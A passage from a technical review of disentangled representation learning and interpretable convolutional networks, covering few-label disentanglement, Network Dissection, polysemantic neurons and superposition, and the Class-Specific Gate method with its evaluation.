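The theorem no longer applies once a method has access to some of the true factor values. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models to measure how many labels are needed. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures, and 100 is only 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of the car dataset.

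Labels can be used to choose among models that were trained without them. Ranking the models by MIG or DCI on 100 labelled pictures gave much the same order as most scores computed on 10,000 pictures. An afternoon of labelling is therefore enough to find the random seeds that happened to produce good models.

The other use is in training. Scale each factor to a value $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and let $\mu_i$ be the encoder's mean for latent variable $i$ and $s$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the same range. The added penalty is

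$$R = -\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log s(\mu_i) + (1 - y_i)\log\big(1 - s(\mu_i)\big) \Big].$$

This assigns factor $i$ to latent variable $i$, so a rotated code that reconstructs the images equally well now has a higher loss. With 100 labelled images, a model trained this way beat models that used labels only for selection in 70.5% of comparisons. An encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than models that also learned from the unlabelled images.

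Coarse or noisy labels worked nearly as well as exact ones. Training with labels still beat using them only for model selection in 64.8% of comparisons when the labels had at most five values per factor, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Leaving out factors did more damage. With only two factors labelled, training had no advantage at 100 pictures (50.0%) but won 62.6% of comparisons at 1,000. The researchers advised labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

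### Agreement between runs and recovery of the factors

In the 12,000-model study, a low score could mean that training gave a different code each time, or that it reliably gave the same wrong one. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate the two. (Locatello is one of the authors.) Representations are statistically identifiable if two training runs, $f$ and $f'$, agree up to a simple transformation $h$ and a small error:

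$$\| f - h \circ f' \| \le \epsilon$$

They are structurally identifiable if $h \circ f$ is equally close to the true factors. A network that produced the mixed code of sums and differences in every run would have the first property exactly, but would lack the second if $h$ may only reorder units and flip signs.

Nelson and colleagues proved that codes from different runs nearly agree, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the networks have the same outputs and the decoder roughly preserves distances. This means that a small step anywhere in the code must change the output by a similar amount. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation. The result is close to the true factors, up to order and sign, if the autoencoder also reconstructs perfectly, the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the true process that turns factors into pictures roughly preserves distances.

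These conditions rule out both kinds of undetectable mixing in the theorem. A plain rotation of Gaussian factors preserves distances and goes undetected, so the factors must not be Gaussian. With non-Gaussian factors, the map has to stretch and squeeze the code before and after rotating it, which distorts distances. The data condition is plausible for simple movements. A white square that slides sideways gains pixels on one edge and loses them on the other at a constant rate, so equal steps change the picture equally. Nelson and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to test on a real network.

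In practice, the method is to train a plain autoencoder, with no noise or independence penalty, and then run ICA on its code. They compared it with specialised methods on four datasets. The last column gives the result on the robot-arm photographs, and the other columns give averages.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness | Modularity, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
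| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79 on 3DShapes, so the autoencoder had already learned something close to a linear mixture of the factors. But ICA barely helped on the only real photographs. The figures for the specialised methods come from an earlier study, and the settings for all methods were chosen using labels. The recipe itself needs no labels, but these scores are its best case.

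Nelson and colleagues also tested ICA on cell microscopy images, for which there were no true factors to compare with. Biologists use such images to see whether disabling a gene changes a cell, but the images also differ between plates, microscopes and laboratories. The researchers took the code of OpenPhenom, a large network trained to fill in hidden parts of cell images, and trained classifiers on it to tell altered cells from normal ones. They tested the classifiers on plates not used in training and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. For the gene MTOR, it was 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after rescaling the code to remove correlations, and 0.705 after rescaling and ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679. Since a rotation neither adds nor removes information, the difference must come from the choice of axes, which matters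 to these classifiers because they split the data on one unit at a time. ICA did best for all six genes, although its gain over rescaling alone was only 0.004 to 0.025.

### From the theorem to class labels

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, also cites the theorem as a challenge to VAEs and InfoGAN, and adds that the VAE methods are sensitive to settings and seeds. It describes its own method for training class-specific filters as using class labels as weak supervision.

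They state the theorem correctly, including the condition that it applies only without inductive biases. It is a fair reason to want some extra information, but it doesn't favour labels over restrictions on the model or the data. And a class label covers only one factor. Suppose the dot from the earlier example comes in several classes, with position and size independent of class. Rotating position and size by 45 degrees leaves every label as it was, and the labelled pictures keep exactly the same distribution. The few-label study avoided this problem by labelling all the factors, or at least two of them. (Class labels can help with other factors whose distributions differ suitably between classes.)

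Labels alone don't produce class-specific filters either. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels still shows filter-class entanglement. The method of Liang and colleagues also restricts the model, using a gate that limits how many classes each filter may serve.

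## Looking for concepts in single filters: Network Dissection

Training an ordinary image classifier only rewards the right class at the output, so nobody specifies what its filters should detect. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that many filters still match a concept people have a word for, and that most of these matches disappear when one looks at the same layer along different axes.

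### Scoring a filter against labelled regions

Bau and colleagues merged several sets of annotated pictures into one, called Broden. Its labels cover more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most of them mark exact pixels. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". They scored each filter $k$ in four steps:

1. Run every picture $x$ through the network and collect the filter's activation map.
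2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the filter's activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare this with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled with concept $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

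This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A filter counts as a detector of a concept if the ratio is above 0.04. If several concepts meet this threshold, only the one with the highest ratio counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its filters detect.

The threshold is low. If a filter marks 100 pixels, the label covers 300, and they share 16, the ratio is 16/384, or about 0.042. The filter counts as a detector even though 84% of the pixels it marks lie outside the label. A "cat detector" in this sense may also respond to other things. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

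Human raters also checked the automatic labels for AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In its last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 filters. For those filters, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and a human description 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

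### The rotation experiment

Earlier work had found that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If that were generally true, we would learn little from a filter's label about how the network organises information, because almost any combination of units in the layer could be labelled too.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the same AlexNet layer. They treated the 256 filter outputs at each position as a vector and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as the angle grew.

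The rotation can't change accuracy, because the rest of the network can undo it, as a VAE's decoder can. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification but differ greatly in how many of their filters a person can name.

The separate and mixed codes for the four pictures also differ by a rotation, up to scale and order. Scores computed one unit at a time differ between the two codes, but both codes satisfy the definition of Higgins and colleagues. Calling a layer disentangled because its filters match concepts is therefore a claim about the choice of axes as well as the layer.

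Bau and colleagues didn't establish why training settles on these axes. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies its nonlinear function to each filter's output separately, so rotating a layer would change what the network computes unless an extra step undid the rotation. The diagonal posterior in VAEs breaks rotational symmetry in a similar way.

Training choices also affect the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely, but they didn't test this. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further added few new concepts. Networks trained on scenes, which contain many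 objects, had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, and a network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors.

### Training a filter to detect one part

Network Dissection measures filters after training. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) instead changed the training so that each filter in the top layers would respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. The method used no labels for parts.

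Suppose a filter's activation map $x$ has $n \times n$ positions. The method compares the map with $n^2 + 1$ fixed templates. One of them, $T^-$, has the value $-\tau$ everywhere and stands for "the part is absent". Each of the others stands for "the part is at position $\mu$". It has the value $\tau$ at $\mu$, falls to zero at a quarter of the map's width, and reaches $-\tau$ at half the width. The fit between a map and a template is

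$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

where $t_{ij}$ are the template's values and $Z_T$ is a normalising constant. The loss for the filter is the negative mutual information between maps and templates, which Zhang and colleagues rewrote as

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x)$$

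The first term is constant. In the second, $\mathbf{T}'$ records only whether the part is present, so the term is small when the map makes the part's presence or absence clear. The third is small when the map points to a single position. A filter that responds to both eyes of a cat would have a large third term, and one that responds to cats and dogs alike would have a large second term.

The method assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most on average. For pictures of that category, training pushes the filter's map towards the template centred on its strongest response. For all other pictures, it pushes the map towards $T^-$, which represents no response. The template centred on the peak also masks out activations far from it.

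The filters in the 2017 paper are class-specific by design. Each is meant to respond to one category and not to others, and the category labels determine which template each picture is pushed towards during training. Zhang and colleagues listed filters for parts shared between categories as future work. *PICNN* (2023), which presents a later class-specific network, is therefore wrong to state that the earlier filters are not class-specific because their training ignores class. But Zhang and colleagues tested each filter's part on pictures of its own category and never reported how much the filter responded to other categories, so they did not directly measure how far training achieved their aim.

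They recorded how often each filter matched its best-matching part, and this improved considerably. They counted a filter as matching a part in a picture if the intersection over union was above 0.2, a much stricter limit than 0.04. The table gives averages for three versions of VGG, another family of classifiers, trained to tell six kinds of animal apart.

| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, modified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, modified |
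|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |

The position of the strongest response also became more consistent relative to landmarks on the animal. In AlexNet, the variation in position for bird photographs fell from 0.150 to 0.070 of the image diagonal.

The accuracy gains may partly reflect an extra convolutional layer in the modified networks. These networks did worse at separating one category from everything else, with VGG-16's accuracy falling from 98.7% to 95.4% on the same animals. Most of the filters specialised in heads, so a layer of filters for nameable parts may still describe little of the animal.

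### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible causes. The network may represent concepts along directions that don't match its individual units, as in the rotation experiment, or it may represent more concepts than it has units.

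The second case is called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with five concepts stored in two units. One can picture the concepts as five arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. If only "apple" is active, projecting the two units' activations onto each arrow gives 1 for apple, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies apple. If only apple's two neighbours, "dog" and "heart", are active, the readings are 0.62 for apple and 0.19 for both dog and heart. The same threshold then gives the wrong answer, so the scheme works only if such combinations are rare.

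Rotating the axes can't fix this, because two axes can't line up with all five arrows. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer using a larger set of rarely active features. The result only approximates the original layer.

By the early 2020s, the standard view was that single units mostly mix concepts. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, describe entangled concepts as the dominant reason the features of convolutional networks are hard to interpret, and cite work on network dissection in support. The 2017 result supports this only in part, since Bau and colleagues concluded that the units they found pointed to a partly disentangled representation.

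### Splitting a mixed filter in two

Hesse and colleagues found a way to separate some mixtures without changing what the network computes. They worked on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each channel in that layer is the output of a single filter, and channel 1660 responded strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

Their method first looks for channels that matter for two classes. Such a channel may still detect a single thing, such as fur shared by two breeds of dog. To check for this, the method computes how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel's response, separately for each class, and compares the two lists by cosine similarity. The channel counts as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, as it was for clocks and cauliflowers (0.47).

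Then the method divides the channel's incoming weights. Let $w_1$ be the weights from inputs that matter mainly for the first class, $w_2$ those for the second, and $w_s$ the rest. The first new channel has weights $w_1 + w_s$ and the second $w_2 + w_s$. Since the shared weights now occur twice, a third channel subtracts them once:

$$(w_1 + w_s) + (w_2 + w_s) - w_s = w_1 + w_2 + w_s$$

The two new channels add up to the original channel, so the network's outputs stay the same. Hesse and colleagues averaged the results over all the polysemantic channels they found in the layer. On pictures of the first class, the matching new channel had 114% of the original activation and the other had −9%. On pictures of the second class, the matching channel had 125% and the other had −21%.

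The method needs class labels, and so far it has split channels into only two concepts at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. It collects the pictures or image regions that activate a unit most, computes what each unit in the previous layer contributed, and groups similar patterns of contributions. The clustering method determines the number of groups. DUNE then gives each group its own subunit and divides the original weights so that the subunits add up exactly to the old unit. It also works on vision transformers, a newer design that doesn't rely on convolution.

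Exact splitting makes a unit easier to inspect, but later layers still receive only the sum of the new channels. Unless someone intervenes on those channels, later layers can't distinguish a clock response from a cauliflower response by that sum alone.

### Are the mixtures real?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed the standard view, which he had helped to establish, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay covers both image classifiers and language models. He argues, as what he calls a working hypothesis, that most apparent mixtures either have a common theme that researchers had missed or result from poor tools and fixable faults in the architecture.

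He now reads the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The response to flames is good evidence for his reading, since a unit that detected only cats and cars would not respond to them. Broden has no category for shapes or poses, so Network Dissection would at best have labelled this unit with one of the objects that contain a V.

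Cammarata found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After he added later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the layer's units easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser units, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than more arbitrary mixtures.

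In language models, the units are neurons in the middle layer of each processing block. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some of the improvement over earlier studies comes from newer models. On GPT-2 XL, which he and others had studied in 2023, the share rose from 1.7% to about 70% in a sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

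These figures depend on what counts as one concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one concept with offshoots, but by a stricter standard it could count as two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's standard is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

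Other studies have reached similar conclusions with tests that rely less on such judgments. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) as a companion to his essay. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a large part of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

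In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same word for each. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns what neurons contribute to the output.

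### What carries over to image classifiers

Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 apply directly to image classifiers, but the near-perfect figure is for the improved architecture. When he retrains the original, its deep layers are still messy. Techniques that aid training can also make units less clean, as batch normalisation did in AlexNet.

The language-model percentages don't apply to convolutional filters, and in most layers neither does the "John" test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron in a language model adds its activation times one fixed vector to a running total that later layers use. Researchers can translate that vector into words. A convolutional filter produces a map, which each filter in the next layer combines with other maps using its own weights. The closest equivalent is the last layer of a network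 like ResNet-50, where each channel adds its average activation, times a fixed weight for each class, to that class's score.

The V-shape example also raises a doubt about how Hesse and colleagues identify polysemantic channels. A unit could detect the same V from cat-like inputs in one picture and car-like inputs in another. Because the contributions from the previous layer would differ, their method would count the unit as polysemantic even though it detects one shape. Perhaps digital clocks and cauliflowers also share a pattern, though nobody seems to have proposed one.

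A filter can have a single meaning without being class-specific. The V detector, for example, serves at least two classes, so it is part of the filter-class entanglement that class-specific training tries to remove. Cammarata's essay, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, describes more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that each detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Those units come close to what generative-model researchers call disentangled, because they represent pose separately from class, but a rule that each filter may serve only one class would forbid them.

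## Training each filter to serve one class: the Class-Specific Gate

The simplest way to get class-specific filters is to assign each filter to a class before training. Several groups had done this before Liang and colleagues introduced their Class-Specific Gate in 2020. The gate instead learns the assignment during training and lets similar classes share a filter.

### Assigning units in advance

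Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*, wanted better accuracy rather than interpretability. The hidden layers of an ordinary classifier learn about classes only indirectly, through errors at the output, so they gave a late hidden layer a target of its own. In their example, the layer has seven neurons. Two belong to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3, so the target for every picture of class 2 is

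$$q = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).$$

The training loss adds the distance from this target to the usual classification loss $L_c$:

$$L = L_c + \alpha\,\lVert q - A x \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ holds the layer's activations, $A$ is a learned matrix that mixes them, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. In a network with 4,096 such neurons and 101 classes of video, each class received 40 neurons, and the remaining 56 went to the classes that varied most in appearance.

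On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the error fell from 10.41% to 9.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.7%. However, the ImageNet baseline was a rerun that scored several points below the published version of the same network, and the improved network still fell slightly short of the published one.

The loss applies to the activations after the matrix $A$ mixes them, so the original neurons may still respond to many classes. Jiang and colleagues found that, even after mixing, pictures partly activated neurons assigned to other classes, and saw no reason to forbid this.

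Other designs put class structure in other parts of the network. *FICNN* (2023), a survey of interpretable networks, names capsule networks, which add a new kind of layer, as one of the earliest deep class-specific designs. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) still uses fixed assignments, giving every neuron or filter in every learned layer a class. It trains the network without backpropagation, the usual method of passing errors back through the layers. When the network misclassifies an image or classifies it correctly by too small a margin, the learning rule strengthens active connections into neurons of the correct class and weakens those into neurons of the highest-scoring wrong class.

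Liang and colleagues objected that fixed assignments are inflexible. These assignments usually give each class about the same number of filters, although some classes may need more, and they prevent classes such as cats and dogs from sharing a filter for fur.

### The gate matrix

The gate is a matrix $G$ with a row for each of the $C$ classes and a column for each of the $K$ filters in the last convolutional layer. The entry $G_c^k$, between 0 and 1, describes how relevant filter $k$ is to class $c$. For a training image with label $y$, the network multiplies each filter's activation map by that filter's entry in row $y$. An entry of 0 blocks the filter, and 1 leaves its activation map unchanged.

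The network can therefore make two predictions with the same weights. The standard path uses all the filters and gives the class probabilities $\tilde y$. The gated path uses only what the gate lets through and gives $\tilde y^G$.

In the ideal case, every column of $G$ is one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each filter serves exactly one class. Liang and colleagues call a layer's filters ideally class-specific if applying some gate of this kind makes little difference to classification performance. The definition depends on which filters the network needs for each class, so a filter assigned to buses could respond to cats and still qualify, as long as blocking it for cats didn't hurt classification.

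Training directly towards the ideal case has two problems. Classes often share high-level features, so one class per filter may be too strict. One-hot columns, like categorical codes in a VAE, also lack a useful gradient, and trying every option is infeasible because ten classes and 64 filters allow $10^{64}$ one-hot gates.

Liang and colleagues therefore let the entries take any value from 0 to 1, but require each column to keep at least one entry equal to 1:

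$$\max_c G_c^k = 1 \quad \text{for every filter } k$$

Every filter must remain fully open to at least one class. Otherwise, training could make the gate look sparse by shrinking all its entries together.

### The loss

The full objective has three terms, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

$$L(\theta, G) = \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y_\theta) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y_\theta^G) + \lambda_2\,\psi\big(\max(0,\; \lVert G \rVert_1 - g)\big)$$

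CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The first term rewards accuracy with all the filters, and the second rewards accuracy with only the filters open to the correct class. In the third term, $\lVert G \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the gate's entries, $g$ is a limit for that sum, and $\psi$ measures how far the sum exceeds it. The limit must be at least $K$, because each of the $K$ columns contains a 1.

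### One picture through the gate

Suppose a classifier has three classes and six filters, with this gate:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Filter 5 | Filter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filter 6 might detect fur, which cats and dogs share. The entries add up to 6.5, so a budget of 6 would give an excess of 0.5, and a budget of 7 would give none.

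A picture of a cat produces average activations of (2, 1, 0.5, 0, 1, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the cat score be the sum of filters 1, 2 and 6, the dog score the sum of filters 3, 4 and 6, and the bus score the value of filter 5. On the standard path, the scores are 4 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 1 for bus. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives "cat" a probability of 88%.

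The gated path multiplies the activations by the cat row, which leaves (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). The scores become 3.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" rises to 93%.

No term in the loss directly penalises filter 5 for responding to the cat, because the gate blocks that response. Training presumably discourages it indirectly. On the gated path, filter 5 can help only with buses, so the classifier learns to treat it as evidence for a bus. On the standard path, the filter's response to a cat then wrongly raises the bus score, and training reduces that response.

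Now suppose someone had labelled the same picture "dog". The dog row leaves (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 1), and the scores are 1 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0 for bus, so the gated path classifies the cat as a dog. That is why the network drops the gate at test time. Choosing a row requires the label, which is what the network has to predict, and the choice of row can determine the answer. (The label reaches the gated path during training too, a leak that *PICNN* later tried to close.)

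### Alternating training and projection

The gate blocks most filters for any given picture, so the gated path gives a much weaker gradient than the standard path. Training on both at once could therefore converge poorly. Liang and colleagues instead alternated between them:

1. In a gated epoch (one pass through the training data), the network predicts through the gate. Training adjusts both the gate and the weights to reduce the second and third terms of the loss.
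2. After each update, a projection step divides every column of the gate by its largest entry and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1.
3. In a standard epoch, the network predicts without the gate, and training adjusts only the weights to reduce the first term.

Training on CIFAR-10 used the gate in one epoch out of every three. Accuracy rose and fell with this cycle at first, but it ended slightly higher than when both paths were trained together.

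The projection step restores the condition that every column contains a 1. For example, if an update changes a column to (1.25, 0.5, −0.1), dividing by 1.25 gives (1, 0.4, −0.08), and clipping gives (1, 0.4, 0). Projection has shrunk the second entry from 0.5 to 0.4, although the update did not change it. Projection can therefore make the gate sparser than the budget requires, as Liang and colleagues observed on ImageNet.

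### The mutual information score

To measure how class-specific the filters are, Liang and colleagues introduced the mutual information score (MIS). Let $a_k$ be the average of filter $k$'s activation map, and let $\mathbf{1}_{y=c}$ be 1 for pictures of class $c$ and 0 for all others. Then

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c\, I\big(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c}\big).$$

The score is the mutual information between each filter and the class it is most informative about, averaged over filters. It is in nats because it was computed with scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*.

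The maximum score depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, membership in one class has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so no filter can score higher. A filter that is on for exactly two classes scores about 0.19, and one that is on for exactly three scores about 0.13.

MIS gives the same score to a filter that responds only to planes and a filter that responds to everything except planes, because both carry the same amount of information about planes. It also doesn't measure whether every class has a filter.

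It also penalises filters that represent anything other than class. In the world of four pictures, the separate code's MIS is half a bit, because its position unit carries no information about the animal. A code that stores the animal twice and discards the position reaches the maximum MIS of 1 bit.

### Results on three datasets

Liang and colleagues compared ResNets trained with the gate to ResNets trained normally. The last column gives the average sum of a filter's gate entries, calculated from their measure of the gate's sparsity. This sum is 1 for a one-hot gate.

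| Dataset | Network | Classes | Filters | Accuracy, gate training | Accuracy, standard training | Average gate sum per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10 | 64 | 0.9192 | 0.9169 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 512 | 0.6784 | 0.6976 | 1.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, six animals | ResNet-152 | 6 | 2,048 | 0.8518 | 0.8447 | 1.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the gate raised MIS from 0.1119 to 0.1603, or from about a third of the maximum to about half. The filters became clearly more class-specific but remained far from ideal. Accuracy differed by only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures, which could easily be chance because there is only one figure for each network. *PICNN* reports a much worse result for the gate on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, 0.830 against 0.952 for standard training.

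The relaxation seems to have made little difference in this CIFAR-10 network. An average sum of 1.0 means that almost every column was one-hot, with its filter serving a single class. Yet when Liang and colleagues examined 20 such networks, they found that each class typically had about six filters to itself and that all the classes together shared about four more. They don't reconcile the two findings.

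On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, although Liang and colleagues say the method does not reduce accuracy. The drop may have occurred because there are fewer filters than classes. The gate's entries add up to about 820, or 0.8 per class, so on average the gated path had to recognise a class with less than one fully open filter.

The MIS figures for ImageNet, 0.6259 with the gate and 0.5514 without, can't be correct under the definition above, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of class membership, which is about 0.008 nats for one class in a thousand. Liang and colleagues may have calculated the score differently for this dataset, but the published figures are not evidence that the filters became more class-specific. On PASCAL VOC, where standard training gave a plausible 0.1428, the gate raised the score as it did on CIFAR-10.

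### Removing the plane filters

MIS measures only an association between filters and classes. To test whether the network depends on the filters assigned to a class, Liang and colleagues removed every filter whose gate entry for "plane" was above 0.5. The network could no longer recognise planes. The normally trained network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that planes activated most, about six of the 64. Removing the filters for two classes at once had a similar effect.

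This is probably the paper's best evidence for specialisation, because it comes from an intervention. It also shows a drawback of the gate. Unlike the standard network, the gated network had no other filters to compensate when it lost a few.

To study misclassifications, Liang and colleagues compared each class's average filter activations with each row of the gate. When the network classified pictures correctly, the activations aligned mostly with the row for the true class. When it misclassified them, the activations also resembled the rows of similar classes, such as trucks for cars or ships for planes. The researchers suggest that features shared by both classes cause these errors.

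### Near-orthogonal filters

The cosine of the angle between two filters' weight vectors measures how similar the filters are, and it is 0 when the vectors are orthogonal. To simplify the comparison, Liang and colleagues fixed the gate in advance for this experiment, although they otherwise wanted to avoid predefined assignments. In ResNet-20, each class had six filters of its own and all classes shared four more. In AlexNet, each class had 25 of its own and all classes shared six more.

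Filters trained with the gate were strongly correlated if they served the same class and close to orthogonal if they served different classes, while standard training produced no clear pattern of correlations. In both networks, the gate roughly halved the average correlation between different classes' filters, calculated from the filters that each class activated most.

They explain that a filter for planes should respond strongly to the features that planes produce in the previous layer, so its weights point towards those features. A filter for another class should respond to those features as little as possible, so its weights are nearly perpendicular to them.

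This orthogonality is between the patterns that filters for different classes detect, and all these filters concern the same factor, class. It differs from the orthogonality that makes factors identifiable in the work of Simon and colleagues, which is between the changes that separate factors cause in a picture.

### Finding objects and detecting attacks

If a filter responds mainly to one class, its activation map should also show where the object is. Liang and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC by marking the region where a filter was most active and comparing it with the animal's true outline. They scored each filter on the class it located best. For cats, the average intersection over union was 0.467 with the gate and 0.382 without it. When they combined the maps of all the filters, the average was 0.403 with the gate and 0.368 without it. Scores for most other classes improved too.

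The gate may not explain all of the improvement. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, but according to one version of the paper's appendix, they had different numbers of layers kept fixed during training. The conference version, *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* by Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, instead describes a single setup in which only the last two blocks, the gate and the final layer were trainable. In both versions, the learning rate was a hundred times higher in gated epochs than in standard ones.

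The other application was detecting adversarial samples, pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Such a picture still resembles its original class in the early layers but resembles the attacker's target class in the late layers. Liang and colleagues expected this mismatch to be easier to see if the late filters were class-specific. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to detect altered pictures from the activations in every layer. The table gives its error rates for three standard attacks, averaged over five repetitions, by the number of training pictures per class.

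| Attack | Training | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | standard | 4.76% | 4.60% | 4.15% |
| FGSM | gate | 4.50% | 3.94% | 3.84% |
| PGD | standard | 5.03% | 6.20% | 4.08% |
| PGD | gate | 4.52% | 3.95% | 3.25% |
| CW | standard | 7.33% | 6.76% | 6.46% |
| CW | gate | 7.03% | 6.18% | 5.87% |

The gate did better in all nine comparisons, but usually by less than one percentage point. For PGD, the standard network's error rose from 5.03% to 6.20% even though the detector had twice as much training data, so chance seems to affect these figures by about as much as the gate does.

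The gated network was also harder to fool with two attacks that use only a network's predicted probabilities. They succeeded 2% of the time against it, compared with 14% and 15% against the standard network. Liang and colleagues only guessed at the reason. Such attacks can also fail because the probabilities give them too little guidance, so stronger attacks would be needed to show that the network is robust.

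### Class labels as weak supervision

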